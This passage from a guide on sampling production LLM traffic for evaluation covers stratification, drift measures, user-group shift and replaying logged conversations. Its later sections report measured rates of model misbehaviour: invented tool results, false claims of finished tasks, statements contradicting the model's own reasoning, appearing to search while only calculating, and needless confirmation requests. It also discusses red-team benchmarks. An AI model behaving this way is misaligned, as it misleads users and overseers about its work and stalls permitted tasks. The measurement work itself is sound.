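The extra legal comparisons were still worth having. With only 50, the margin around the 35% would have been 13.2 points, for a range of 22% to 48%. With 200, the margin is 6.6 points and the range is 28% to 42%, so the team can be confident that the new model is worse at legal drafting. The overall result is slightly less precise, with a margin of 3.4 points instead of the 3.1 the team would have had by drawing 700, 250 and 50 comparisons, in proportion to traffic. The 1,000 comparisons describe traffic as precisely as about 830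 drawn in proportion.

Drawing in proportion is close to ideal for the overall figure because w × (1 − w) is almost the same in every stratum, between 0.23 and 0.25. A different allocation improves the overall estimate only if outcomes vary much more in some strata than in others. In *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested when this happens. They hid published human judgements, including three sets of preferences, and revealed only those drawn under each sampling plan. For the preference data, they grouped comparisons into strata by how strongly a language model favoured one of the two outputs.

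They found it hard to improve on proportional sampling within these strata followed by the weighted average above. With ten strata, the best fixed linear correction based on the scores reduced the mean squared error by only another 1% to 5%. Sampling unequal numbers from the strata helped more in some datasets but made the estimate worse in others, because people's judgements sometimes varied widely where the language model was confident. Adjusting the numbers after a pilot beat plans based on the scores alone in only one of eight tests on preference data. A team without strong evidence about where judgements vary should therefore sample in proportion, and add comparisons only in strata whose results it wants to report separately.

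The team has to calculate each stratum's share of traffic from the full log, so it usually has a program assign requests to strata. The program's mistakes don't bias the weighted win rate if the team uses the same labels to draw the sample and calculate the shares, but they do affect what each stratum's result means. According to Tsymboi and colleagues, T-Tech's classifier matched the human consensus on task type in 90.6% to 99.6% of cases. At 90.6%, nearly one request in ten has the wrong label, so a "coding" win rate includes some requests for other tasks.

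### Near-duplicates

Removing near-duplicates changes the proportions of tasks in the evaluation set. For example, a company's software might send 100,000 requests a day, 30,000 of which classify customer complaints, all with the same instructions and a different complaint at the end. If the team keeps only one of these near-duplicates, a task that makes up 30% of traffic almost disappears from the set. A new model could then be much worse at that task without affecting the evaluation result.

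Tsymboi and colleagues measured this effect on T-Tech's traffic, which consists largely of such templates. They compared the mix of internal services in each sample with the mix in the full pool, using a distance that is zero for identical mixes. A uniform random sample had a distance of 0.001, but many of its prompts were nearly the same. A sample built by repeatedly picking the prompt least like those already chosen had a distance of 0.683. Their own method groups prompts by template and gives each template a quota proportional to the square root of its count, so a template with 10,000 requests gets ten times as many places as one with 100, rather than a hundred times as many. The resulting sample had a distance of 0.281 and slightly more varied prompts than the second sample.

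The better coverage comes with a loss of representativeness, since 0.281 is much further from production than 0.001, though Tsymboi and colleagues say there is no such loss. Weights could restore each template's share, but not the mix of examples within it, because the method picks the most varied examples there instead of drawing at random. A team could get both variety and an average that reflects production by using the same square-root quotas, drawing randomly within each template and weighting the results.

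### Several turns from one user

The margins of error so far assume that every comparison is independent. Turns from one user usually are not, because someone who likes short answers will have a reason to prefer the terser model every time. Statisticians measure this with a correlation, r, which is 0 if a user's turns are no more alike than strangers' turns and 1 if all of a user's comparisons have the same result. With m turns from each user, n comparisons are worth

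n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

independent ones. Suppose a team samples 1,000 turns, five from each of 200 users, and the correlation is 0.2. The divisor is 1 + 4 × 0.2 = 1.8, so the sample is worth about 556 independent turns. The margin of error rises from 3.1 points to 4.2.

Taking more turns from the same 200 users soon stops helping, because the sample can never be more informative than 200 / 0.2 = 1,000 independent turns. One turn from each of 556 users would be as informative as the original sample, with little more than half as many judgements. Costs may fall by less than that, because a judge who has already read a long conversation can quickly compare a second pair of outputs from it.

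Real users do not contribute equal numbers of turns, so the formula is best for planning. For the final margin, the team can draw users at random with replacement, keep all of each user's turns, recalculate the weighted win rate, and repeat this a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the results is the range to report. If the sample is stratified, the redraws should be stratified the same way. For business traffic, the team may need to redraw organisations instead of users, since colleagues often use the same templates.

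### When the sample contains no failures

If a team checks 1,000 requests for a serious fault, such as an answer that reveals another customer's data, and finds none, the fault could still occur in as many as 0.3% of requests. For a product that receives ten million requests a month, that rate would mean 30,000 failures a month. The 0.3% figure comes from the chance that n independent requests contain no case, which is (1 − p)ⁿ if the fault's true rate is p. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

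In the stratified example, the rule applies to each stratum separately, so finding no failures would still be consistent with failure rates of up to 0.6% in everyday writing, 1% in coding and 1.5% in legal drafting. Clustering also raises the limit for the whole sample. If failures are as concentrated in particular users as preferences are, the 1,000 turns are equivalent to 556 independent ones, and the overall rate could be as high as about 0.5%.

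By the same rule, a team that wants a 95% chance of seeing a failure that affects one request in 10,000 has to check about 30,000 requests, which is usually too many for people to read.

### Removing personal data

Before anyone reads the sample, the team should replace each account name or number with a random code. The code keeps each user's requests together, which the team needs to calculate margins of error and to separate training data from test data. Someone with the key can still trace the code to a person, so the data is pseudonymous, not anonymous. CNIL recommends anonymising data soon after collection and treats pseudonyms as the fallback.

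Removing the account name from a chat leaves everything the user typed. Christakis notes that Google and Anthropic separate chats from accounts before human review, but that names, unusual facts and the story the user tells can still identify someone.

How the team handles personal details affects what the evaluation set represents. Dropping every request that contains a name removes most letters, CVs and emails, which leaves too much trivia and code. Replacing every name with the same placeholder keeps those requests but spoils some of the tasks, since a judge cannot tell whether a model addressed a letter to the right person. Invented names usually preserve the task if they are consistent throughout a conversation. Dates, places and employers may need the same treatment. Both models must then answer the altered request, and the team should count how many requests it changed or dropped in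 each stratum.

### Splitting, freezing and documenting

If the same log will also supply training data, the team should assign each user's requests entirely to either the training set or the evaluation set. One person's requests often share a document, a template or a project, so splitting requests at random would put near-copies of training examples in the evaluation set. A simple way to assign users is to apply a fixed formula to the user ID, which keeps each person in the same set when the team samples again. A few heavy users can still unbalance the two sets, so the team should compare the task mix and the number of requests per user in each.

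The team then freezes the list of requests before it sees any results. Otherwise it will be tempted to discard requests on which its new model lost, because people easily convince themselves that those requests were unclear. The team should set rules for removing unusable requests before judging starts, and the judges who apply them should not know which model wrote which output.

The documentation should let someone outside the team work out what the set represents. It should at least state the decision the evaluation is meant to inform, the population, the sampling unit, the time window, every exclusion and its size, the sampling probabilities or weights, the version of any classifier used, and the model and system prompt that were live at the time. It should also record the permission under which people may read the conversations.

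CNIL states that the rights to erasure and objection, where they apply, cover annotations as well as the data itself. When a user exercises one of these rights, the developer may have to delete the conversation and its judgements, even from a frozen set. The team should therefore draw a random reserve for each stratum at the start and recalculate the weights whenever it removes a conversation.

### InstructGPT as an early example

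When Ouyang and colleagues (2022) trained InstructGPT, a family of OpenAI models built on GPT-3, they took customer prompts from the Playground, a web page where people could try the models. They excluded requests that customers' finished products sent through the API because informed consent was easier to obtain in the Playground, where an alert told users that their prompts could become training data. The set therefore represents customers experimenting with a model. For most of the project, those customers came from a waiting list that began with OpenAI employees and so favoured people in the employees' networks.

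Ouyang and colleagues removed prompts that shared a long opening passage and kept at most 200 from each user, which limited the influence of heavy users. In the resulting set, 45.6% of prompts asked the model to generate text, 12.4% were open questions, 11.2% asked for brainstorming and 8.4% were chat. Summarisation made up 4.2% and classification 3.5%. About 96% of the prompts were in English. The mix in the full traffic, before this filtering, may have been quite different.

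They filtered personal information out of the training prompts only. Their split by user was very uneven, with an average of 5.35 prompts per customer in the reward model's training data, 27.96 in its validation data and 1.81 in the final test set. The validation data had 14,399 customer prompts from about 515 customers, while the test set had 3,196 prompts from nearly 1,800. If the correlation within customers were 0.2, the validation prompts would be equivalent to at most about 2,250 independent ones and the test prompts to up to 2,750, so the test set could give a more precise estimate with fewer than a quarter as many prompts.

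Any sample of traffic also favours the model that served it, because users learn to write for that model. Prompts written for InstructGPT could put the original GPT-3 at a disadvantage, so Ouyang and colleagues also tested the models on prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3 models. The results did not change significantly.

The best-known evidence on prompt choice in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* is a comparison of InstructGPT with models trained on FLAN and T0, two public collections of existing language datasets with written instructions added. OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on about a million examples from each collection. Judges then compared every model with the same baseline, a GPT-3 model trained on answers written by contractors. The prompts came from customers whose data was not used in training. InstructGPT won 73.4% of its comparisons with the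 baseline, the FLAN model 29.8% and the T0 model 26.8%. In direct comparisons, judges preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78% of the time and to the T0 model 79%.

Ouyang and colleagues attribute the result partly to the task mix, and also suggest that public datasets lack variety. These datasets favour tasks that are easy to score automatically, such as classification and question answering, which made up only about 18% of customers' prompts. Open-ended generation and brainstorming made up about 57%.

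The comparison does not isolate the effect of the prompts, because InstructGPT was also trained with reinforcement learning on preferences from the same team of contractors. Comparing the baseline with FLAN and T0 is fairer, since all three models learned only from example answers, and the baseline outperformed both by a wide margin. But contractors had written 89% of the baseline's training prompts, basing some on uses that customers described when they applied for access. The experiment is therefore good evidence that public task collections were a poor guide to what OpenAI's customers wanted, but much weaker evidence that training prompts have to come from real traffic.

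## Measuring how far a test set is from live traffic

A test set drawn from traffic starts to go out of date as soon as the team freezes it, and a set bought from a vendor may never have resembled the traffic. The simplest way to measure the gap is to compare the share of each kind of request in the test set and in live traffic. Training a classifier to tell test prompts from live ones, or comparing the two sets with an embedding measure such as MAUVE, takes more work but can reveal differences the team didn't think to count.

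The team should also run whichever check it uses on two random samples of live traffic. The samples will differ slightly by chance, and that difference is the baseline.

### Comparing shares

The team sorts the test set and live traffic by task, length, language and turn number, then compares the percentages. The total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in shares, summarizes each comparison in one number. In the invented pilot described earlier, three request types made up 60%, 30% and 10% of the test set, but 10%, 40% and 50% of traffic. The differences are 50, 10 and 40 points, so the distance is 50 points, or 0.5. Multiplying the distance by the gap between the highest and lowest win rates gives the largest error that the wrong mix can cause. The win rates ran from 40% to 70%, so the limit was 0.5 × 30 = 15 points, and the actual error was 13.8.

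Many companies use the population stability index instead, which adds up (p − q) × ln(p/q) over all categories. By custom, they treat a value below 0.10 as little change and a value of 0.25 or more as a reason to act. Ba (2026), in *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems*, objects that these cut-offs don't account for sample size. In Ba's simulated example, a bank's chatbot receives 5,000 requests in each of two weeks, and balance inquiries rise from 25% to 33%. The index is only 0.036, but the quantity to test is the index times nm/(n + m), where n and m are the numbers of requests in the two samples. Here that quantity is about 91. With five categories and no real change in traffic, it would exceed 9.5 only 5% of the time.

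The change is therefore real but may not matter. The total variation distance is 8 points, so even if win rates ranged from 40% to 70% across the five categories, the shift would move the overall win rate by at most 2.4 points. Ba calls the "little change" label misleading, but it would be accurate enough for a team choosing between models that are ten points apart.

A test set can have the same share of each language and task as live traffic and still contain different kinds of requests. Suppose half the requests in both are in Hindi and half are about coding. If Hindi speakers mostly ask about code in the traffic but mostly ask for stories in the test set, separate tables for language and task will show no difference. Such tables also don't show differences within a category. Sorting by task would have put RealSWE's terse bug reports in the same row as the benchmarks' detailed ones.

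### Training a classifier

*Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (Lopez-Paz and Oquab, 2016) describes a check that needs no categories. A team using it takes equal numbers of test prompts and live prompts, labels each with its origin, trains a classifier on part of the data and measures its accuracy on the rest. An accuracy of 50% means the classifier found no difference. With n held-out prompts, chance variation in the accuracy has a standard deviation of about 1/(2√n), or 1.6 percentage points for 1,000 prompts, so a result above 52.6% would happen by chance one time in 20.

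Accuracy is also linked to the total variation distance, which *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation* (2026) uses to compare driving conditions. The best possible classifier has an accuracy of 50% plus half the distance, so if a real classifier reaches 65%, the two sets are at least 30 points apart, give or take sampling error. Low accuracy doesn't show that the sets are close, because a real classifier may be far from the best possible one. With a weak classifier trained on 200 prompts, almost any test set will seem close to live traffic. Lopez-Paz and Oquab point out that simple classifiers miss complicated patterns, while flexible ones need more training data, which leaves fewer prompts for measuring accuracy.

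A classifier can also tell the two samples apart for a trivial reason. If the team replaced names with placeholders in the test set but not in the live sample, the classifier will learn to spot placeholders and may score 95%, even though this difference might not affect the win rate. The team should clean both samples the same way and again split the data by user, so that the classifier cannot succeed by recognising someone's template.

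For these reasons, the classifier's accuracy is less informative than the prompts it classifies. Lopez-Paz and Oquab suggest looking at the examples the classifier is most confident about. Live prompts that it confidently labels as live show what the test set lacks, and someone on the team should read fifty of them.

### Embedding measures such as MAUVE

*MAUVE* (Pillutla, Swayamdipta et al., 2021) introduced a measure for comparing machine-written text with human text, but the measure can compare any two collections of text. A language model turns each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that tends to be similar for similar texts. An algorithm then groups the embeddings from both collections into clusters and calculates the share of each collection in each cluster.

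Call the traffic's cluster shares P and the test set's Q. MAUVE mixes them in varying proportions, R = λP + (1 − λ)Q, and plots a point for each mixture:

( exp(−c × KL(Q|R)), exp(−c × KL(P|R)) )

Here c is a scaling constant and KL(P|R), the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the sum of P × ln(P/R) over the clusters. As λ runs from 0 to 1, the points trace a curve, and the MAUVE score is the area under it. A score of 1 means the cluster shares are identical, and a score near 0 means they hardly overlap.

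One coordinate falls when the test set contains prompts that are rare in traffic, and the other falls when traffic contains requests that are rare in the test set. The area under the curve combines these two faults, and *Exploring Precision and Recall to assess the quality and diversity of LLMs* (2024) finds that MAUVE cannot effectively distinguish the corresponding faults in generated text. This is a serious drawback for test sets, because a team can give surplus prompts less weight but has to collect missing ones.

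The score also depends on the number of texts. *Hacking Generative Perplexity* (Franca and Tong, 2026) scored 12 text generators on samples of different sizes. Every generator scored higher with 128 texts than with 1,024, and one fell from fourth place to eighth as the sample grew. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), a guide to synthetic data, advises fixing the sample size, repeating the calculation on several random samples, and reporting the average with its standard error.

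The choice of embedding matters even more. When Franca and Tong kept the embedding fixed, MAUVE and three other distance measures ranked the generators almost identically, but changing the embedding moved several generators up or down. *SOL* (Kornhardt, Piening and colleagues, 2026) shows how particular embeddings fail. An embedding taken from the last position in a text is barely affected by changes near the beginning, where a system prompt usually is. Averaging over all positions reduces this problem, but the MAUVE score then drops close to zero once stray markers inserted in the text amount to 10% of its words, so it cannot separate moderate differences from severe ones.

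### Reweighting by the density ratio

The weights that corrected the stratified sample earlier are density ratios, q/p, where q is a request type's share of traffic and p is its share of the test set.

For whole requests, a classifier can be used to estimate the density ratio. *Two-Sample Test Based on Classification Probability* (2019) explains that the classifier's odds equal this ratio times a known constant, which is 1 if the two samples are the same size. A test prompt that the classifier rates as 80% likely to be live gets a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4. Small errors matter at the extremes, since a probability of 98% gives a weight of 49 and 99% gives 99. If the classifier has learned to spot placeholders, the weights will be meaningless.

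Even correct weights have a price, because a few heavy prompts then decide the result. The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted prompts that would give about the same precision:

effective sample size = (Σw)² / Σw²

Suppose a set has 1,000 prompts, of which 900 have a weight of 0.5 and 100 have a weight of 5.5. The weights add up to 1,000 and their squares add up to 3,250, so the effective sample size is 1,000,000/3,250, or about 308. The margin of error grows from 3.1 points to 5.6. To get back to 3.1 points, the team could collect 2,250 more prompts in the same proportions, or only 290 more of the heavily weighted kind.

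As with the pilot, weighting cannot make up for requests that are missing from the test set, because they have no results to weight. The effective sample size does not measure this gap. If a set of 1,000 prompts perfectly reproduces four-fifths of traffic but contains nothing from the other fifth, its weights are all equal and its effective sample size is still 1,000.

### Red-team benchmarks and ordinary requests

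The same gap affects safety testing. Kaur (2026) points out in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that a model can pass every test prompt and still fail often in use, if the failures occur on requests that are common in traffic but almost absent from the test. Without an assumption linking the distribution of test prompts to that of live traffic, a perfect test score puts no upper limit on the failure rate in deployment.

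Kaur compared 9,089 real queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M with AdvBench and HarmBench, two public sets of harmful requests used for red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave). Prompts within the benchmarks had an average similarity of 0.18 on a measure based on shared words and 0.19 on one based on embeddings. Benchmark prompts were less similar to the real queries, averaging 0.057 and 0.055 on the same measures.

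Kaur cautions that LMSYS-Chat-1M mostly records ordinary use, so the distance shows only that the benchmarks do not represent ordinary traffic. They could still be close to real attacks, as their designers intended, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to check them against.

Even the narrower conclusion needs a baseline for how similar two random queries from real users are. They are probably not very similar either, since one may ask for a poem and the other for a spreadsheet formula, so some of the contrast may reflect how narrow the benchmarks are. On two other distance measures, the benchmarks were about as far from each other as from the real queries, which suggests that those measures do not distinguish benchmarks from real queries well. Developers already know that few users ask for bomb-making instructions. The distance would be more useful for comparing two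 candidate test sets that are both supposed to represent ordinary use.

### LENS: does a shift in prompts change which model wins?

A distance matters only if it predicts a change in quality. Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, tested this with a framework they call LENS. They took 479,000 English conversations from WildChat, keeping only the first prompt and its answer, and divided them in three ways:

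- **Time.** They cut the data into 12 equal parts in date order, trained models on the earlier parts and tested them on later ones.
- **User group.** They treated each internet address as a user and formed eight groups by how early people joined and how many prompts they sent per day.
- **Place.** They chose nine cities and regions with enough data, including California, Moscow, Paris and Tokyo.

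Seegmiller and Preum fine-tuned three base models, Llama3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B, on each of 27 training sets, producing 81 models in total. They tested 192 combinations of training data and test prompts. In each combination, they compared a model trained on other data with an "oracle", the same base model trained on data from the same group or place as the test prompts, or on data up to and including the test period. GPT-4o judged the two models' answers to 100 prompts.

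| Split | Combinations | MAUVE | Lost to oracle | Beat oracle | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 64 | 0.54 | 44% | 37% | 16% |
| User group | 56 | 0.61 | 87% | 2% | 9% |
| Place | 72 | 0.05 | 88% | 1% | 9% |

For comparison, random samples of WildChat had an average MAUVE of 0.96 with each other. The average loss rate over the three splits was 73%.

That figure does not mean that quality fell by 73%. Two equally good models that tie 16% of the time would each lose 42% of their comparisons, so the 44% loss rate for the shift over time is only about two points worse than equality. The differences across user groups and places are much larger. If each tie counts as half a win, the models trained on other groups or places had win rates of about 6%.

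MAUVE does not explain this contrast. Of the three splits, the user groups had the most similar prompts, yet their loss rate was almost twice that for time. A MAUVE score of 0.54 went with a 77% loss rate when models trained on Tokyo's prompts were tested on California's, but with a 44% loss rate over time. Within each split, lower scores tended to go with higher loss rates, so MAUVE has some value for tracking one kind of change, but a team cannot convert a score into an expected loss of quality.

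The contrast comes partly from the design, because both models in the time split trained on data from the early months, whereas the models for different groups and places trained on separate data.

The training answers might also have differed in quality. Several OpenAI models wrote the answers in WildChat, and Seegmiller and Preum do not report which models answered each group. But if one group had better answers, models trained on its data should have won on other groups' prompts too. The 56 combinations cover every pair of groups in both directions, and the outsider won only 2% of comparisons, so better answers for some groups cannot explain the main result. They could explain some of the small effect over time, because only the oracle learned from the latest answers, which may have come from stronger models.

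Returning users are a more likely cause. Seegmiller and Preum kept test prompts out of the training data, but the same user could appear in both sets. They found the same template several times in a sample of prompts from heavy users, so an oracle may have trained on near-copies of its test prompts. This would be a real advantage for a company whose customers come back every day, but it is little evidence of how well a model will handle new customers. Returning users also seem insufficient as an explanation, because loss rates were similar across combinations, including those with groups of light users, whose prompts were more varied.

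The models also limit the conclusion because they were small and started without instruction training, so a few thousand examples had to teach them to answer requests at all. A leading model with extensive training probably depends much less on any one group's prompts, though the 14-billion-parameter model did no better than the smaller ones. The judge was also a language model, and may have rewarded a style of answer that users would not care about. A result of 87% to 2% between models of the same size should be checked with human judges and with a control in which both models train on random samples of WildChat.

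LENS still shows that the choice of test prompts can decide which model wins an evaluation. Whichever two groups Seegmiller and Preum paired, the model trained on the test group's own data nearly always won. The 73% figure is not a sound basis for predicting what will happen to a large commercial model.

### When to refresh the set

In the time split, MAUVE fell as the time gap between training and test data grew, and the loss rate tended to rise. These results support refreshing a test set but don't show how often to do it, because each "month" is a twelfth of the data rather than a calendar month, and WildChat's users are not any particular company's customers.

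Every week, the team should track the share of requests by task, length, language and turn number, and the share that fits no category. Weekly samples need not be large. Ba calculates that about 2,400 requests a week would give the bank a 90% chance of detecting a shift slightly smaller than the one in the example. Once a month, the team can also train a classifier to tell the test set from recent traffic, using the same sample size each time, and read the live prompts it classifies as live with the highest confidence.

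Each comparison should be between current traffic and traffic from the period when the team drew the test set. If coding's share of traffic grows by half a percentage point a week, comparisons with the previous week will probably miss the change, even though it adds up to 26 points over a year.

Statistical significance is a poor trigger for resampling. Ba notes that a team that runs a weekly test with a 5% false-alarm rate has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, even if nothing changes. In a very large sample, trivial shifts will also be significant. The team should instead recalculate the weighted win rate with the latest shares. If only the proportions have moved, new weights are enough. The team should draw new requests when

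- the effective sample size falls below the number of comparisons the decision needs
- a type of request that the set lacks has become common enough to change the decision (at 4% of traffic, it can move a win rate near 50% by up to 2 points)
- the classifier separates the set from live traffic clearly better than it did when the set was new, and the prompts show a difference that could affect quality
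- the product changes, for example with a new tool, system prompt or market.

When the team resamples the test set, it should keep some of the old prompts. Suppose it compares each release with the same old model, and the win rate falls from 56% in spring to 51% in autumn, after resampling. If the autumn release still wins 56% of the time on the old prompts, the change in requests probably caused the fall. If it wins only 51% of the time there too, the release is probably worse. Keeping 200 old prompts is not enough to distinguish these cases, because the margin of error is about 7 points.

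The fixed prompts gradually stop representing live traffic, and a team that checks results on them for every release will end up tuning its models to them. The team should use them only for comparisons over time and eventually replace them. Each time it replaces them, it should run the old and new prompts on the same two models, so that it knows how much of any later change in the win rate comes from the switch.

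## Replaying past conversations with a new model

An evaluation set drawn from traffic contains requests but not the new model's answers. A team can get those answers by replay, giving the new model a real conversation up to and including one of the user's messages and having it write the next reply. No user sees the reply, so the team can test a model on thousands of real requests before releasing it.

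### From a logged conversation to a preference pair

Suppose someone asks an assistant for a letter to a landlord about a broken boiler, reads the draft and writes "shorter, and less angry". If the team has sampled this second message, it

1. keeps everything the old model had received by then, including the system prompt, the first request, the first draft and any files or tool results
2. deletes the old model's reply to the second message and everything after it
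3. has the new model write a reply, with the settings and tools it would have in production
4. grades that reply, or compares it with another model's.

To make a preference pair, the team has the current model answer the same message, then shows a judge the conversation and the two replies in random order.

It is safer to have both models answer afresh under the same conditions than to reuse the old model's logged reply, although reusing it would save money. The old model may have had a different system prompt or different search results that day. For example, if the user asked which films were showing tonight and the team replays the question three weeks later, the new model will list the wrong films and lose the comparison. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a comparison of GPT-6 Astra with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in which both models answered 54,218 coding tasks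 afresh under the same conditions.

The logged replies are still useful for checking the replay. The team can rerun the current model on its own traffic and have judges compare the fresh replies with the logged ones. The fresh replies should win about half the time. If they win only 43% of 1,000 comparisons, something in the replay differs from production, and the team should find it before testing a new model. A result of 50% is reassuring but not conclusive, because gains on some requests can cancel out losses on others.

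### What replay leaves out

The user never reacts to the new reply. If the new model asks whether the landlord already knows about the boiler, a judge may prefer the model that just rewrote the letter, even though the question would have led to a better letter one turn later. A judge may also choose code that looks right but would have failed when the user ran it. The user's next message in the log can't show whether the judge was right in either case, because the user was responding to the old reply.

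The replayed conversations also contain the old model's mistakes. The user wrote "shorter, and less angry" only because the old model's first draft was long and angry, and a better model might have made that message unnecessary. Replay therefore measures how well the new model continues the old model's conversations, while after release it will be continuing its own.

A team can extend the conversation by having another language model play the user. OpenAI does this in tests about mental health and self-harm, where some problems appear only in long conversations. But these simulated users are deliberately adversarial, so the results do not describe ordinary traffic. In preliminary experiments on misbehaviour, Williams and colleagues found that simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve their estimates. Simulating several turns might help more when estimating preference, since a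 user's opinion of an assistant can depend on the whole conversation, but measuring how real users respond requires a live A/B test.

### OpenAI's deployment simulation

The largest published test of replay is the June 2026 study by Williams and colleagues at OpenAI, who call the method deployment simulation. The study measures how often models misbehave rather than which replies people prefer. It is useful for preference work mainly because it compares representative prompts with selected ones and checks both against what happened after release.

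The study used 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with the exclusions listed earlier. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4 and 200,000 with each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All came from users who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve models.

Williams and colleagues tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven concern harmful content, such as harassment or encouraging emotional dependence. The other nine mostly concern misleading conduct, such as inventing a tool's results or falsely claiming to have finished a task. GPT-5 Thinking graded the last reply in each conversation. To forecast how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave, the researchers had it answer messages that users had sent to GPT-5.2 and measured the share of replies that the grader flagged.

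The team forecast the rate at which the same grader would flag real GPT-5.4 replies from the second and third weeks after release. They filed their first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before releasing GPT-5.4. After the release they made the replay more realistic, and they filed new forecasts on 20 April. Nobody on the team looked at the production results until the next day, so the final forecasts were blind to the outcome, although they were not made entirely before release.

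### Replay against selected hard prompts

For comparison, the researchers used OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, real requests that had led earlier models to misbehave. They cover nine of the harmful-content categories. GPT-5.4 gave an unacceptable reply to 21% of the harassment prompts, but its rate in production was 63 in 100,000, more than 300 times lower. Failure rates on the Challenging Prompts could still be useful if they rose and fell with the production rates.

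Over three releases, a category's production rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. Replay predicted the direction of 12 of these changes (92%), while the hard prompts predicted only 7 (54%). When GPT-5.1 replaced GPT-5, for example, help with violent wrongdoing fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000 replies. Replay showed a fall from 26.1 to 14.3, but the failure rate on the hard prompts rose from 1.8% to 4.1%, so a developer relying on them would have wrongly expected more such help from the new model.

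These figures somewhat overstate replay's advantage over the hard prompts. Three of the hard prompts' six misses were on extremism, where the set gave no prediction because no model failed any prompt. On the other ten large changes, replay was right nine times and the hard prompts seven. On the 14 changes smaller than 1.5-fold, replay was right eight times and the hard prompts nine. The researchers had fixed their forecasts in advance for only four of the 13 large changes, those involving GPT-5.4, and analysed the other nine after the fact.

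Williams and colleagues also tested how well each method predicted the actual rates for GPT-5.4. Replay did better in six of the nine categories (p = 0.047), and an advantage at least this large would arise about 5% of the time if the two methods were equally good. The researchers say this result is not confirmatory because they corrected an error in the hard-prompt estimates after seeing the outcomes. For the forecasts they filed before release, p was 0.13.

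The test also put the hard prompts at a disadvantage. To convert their failure rates into production rates, the researchers fitted a line for each category through only three earlier releases, and a line fitted to so few points can easily be wrong. The results on direction needed no conversion, so they are better evidence that selecting prompts for difficulty distorts comparisons between models.

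### Replay against assuming no change

A developer can also forecast without running any test, by assuming that the new model will misbehave as often as the old one. The study gives no support for the claim that replay does better than this (p = 0.66). A few categories show how mixed the forecasts were, in cases per 100,000 replies:

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
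|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Stating facts its own reasoning contradicts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Using the browser as a calculator while appearing to search | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Replay predicted the threefold rise in false claims about tools almost exactly. But its forecast for what OpenAI calls calculator hacking (the last row) was 21 times too low, and assuming no change would have been much closer.

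Replay came closer to the rate after release than assuming no change did in eight of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the other nine. This is encouraging because large changes matter most for a release decision. However, a developer doesn't know before release which categories will change that much, so can't tell when to trust the replay over the old rate.

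Across 60 pairs of category and release, the forecasts had a correlation of 0.91 with the actual rates on a logarithmic scale. A high correlation is easy to get here because some kinds of misbehaviour are about a hundred times more common than others in every model. Calculated from the published rates, the correlation with GPT-5.4's actual rates was 0.88 for the forecasts and 0.87 for GPT-5.2's old rates. The median error, which OpenAI's June announcement gives as a factor of 1.5, is more informative. With an error of that size, a true rate of 10 in 100,000 would typically produce a forecast of about 15 or 7.

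Replay can also reveal problems that nobody thought to test for. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues found that an automated search through replayed conversations would have exposed it before release. For GPT-5.4, they forecast that no new kind of misbehaviour would occur in more than about three in 100,000 replies, and their search of production traffic found none. That conclusion assumes that the search detects any problem with at least ten cases in the sample. The main evidence for this assumption is the discovery of one fairly common behaviour.

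None of this shows that replay predicts human preference. OpenAI describes replay as a general technique that could apply to any property of a deployed model, but has not published a comparable test for win rates. Measuring a win rate takes far fewer replays than measuring a rare fault, because nearly every pair gives some information, while a fault that affects one reply in 10,000 appears about once in 10,000 replays. Preference is harder to grade than a fault, because a judge has to decide what a stranger would have wanted. Hard prompts should also be a problem for win rates, because they overrepresent requests that the old model handled badly.

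### Where the forecasts went wrong

A forecast can miss because the replay differs from the live product or because users send the new model different requests. Williams and colleagues separated these causes with two comparisons:

- They had GPT-5.4 replay its own traffic, and compared the results with what it had actually done there. The requests were the same, so any difference came from the replay environment.
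- They compared GPT-5.4's replies to GPT-5.2's traffic with its replies to its own traffic. The environment was the same, so any difference came from the requests.

The two errors can partly cancel. The environment caused most of the largest errors, including most of the calculator hacking error. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main fault was that they generated replies with different software from the system that serves users, and they say they have since fixed this.

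Removing personal data can also distort a replay. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) raises the possibility that this step led the grader to flag honest replies as fabricated. A grader could easily make this mistake when the conversation contains an invented name and the reply contains the right one, or the reverse. Human judges could too, so the team should tell them which details it has replaced.

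For a team with limited time, these results suggest fixing the replay environment before worrying about small changes in the mix of requests. The priorities might be different if the product were about to reach new users. In LENS, changing the user group strongly affected which model won, but OpenAI was forecasting for largely the same users from one release to the next.

The team should still use recent conversations. Misbehaviour rates typically varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models, although the largest differences were between models. Changes to the system prompt may explain some of the weekly variation. Williams and colleagues sampled from a long period and later concluded that recent traffic might have been better.

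### Requests that need tools

A coding agent may open files, run tests and contact other services hundreds of times before it replies. If the old agent read three files while fixing a bug and the new agent tries to read a fourth, the log won't contain that file. If the team connects the new agent to the live system instead, the agent could delete or leak data, which is the kind of harm the team is testing for.

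Williams and colleagues used another language model to produce the tool results. They tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees, replaying GPT-5.4's sessions with GPT-5.5. The simulator could consult

- the original session, so that an identical command could get an identical result
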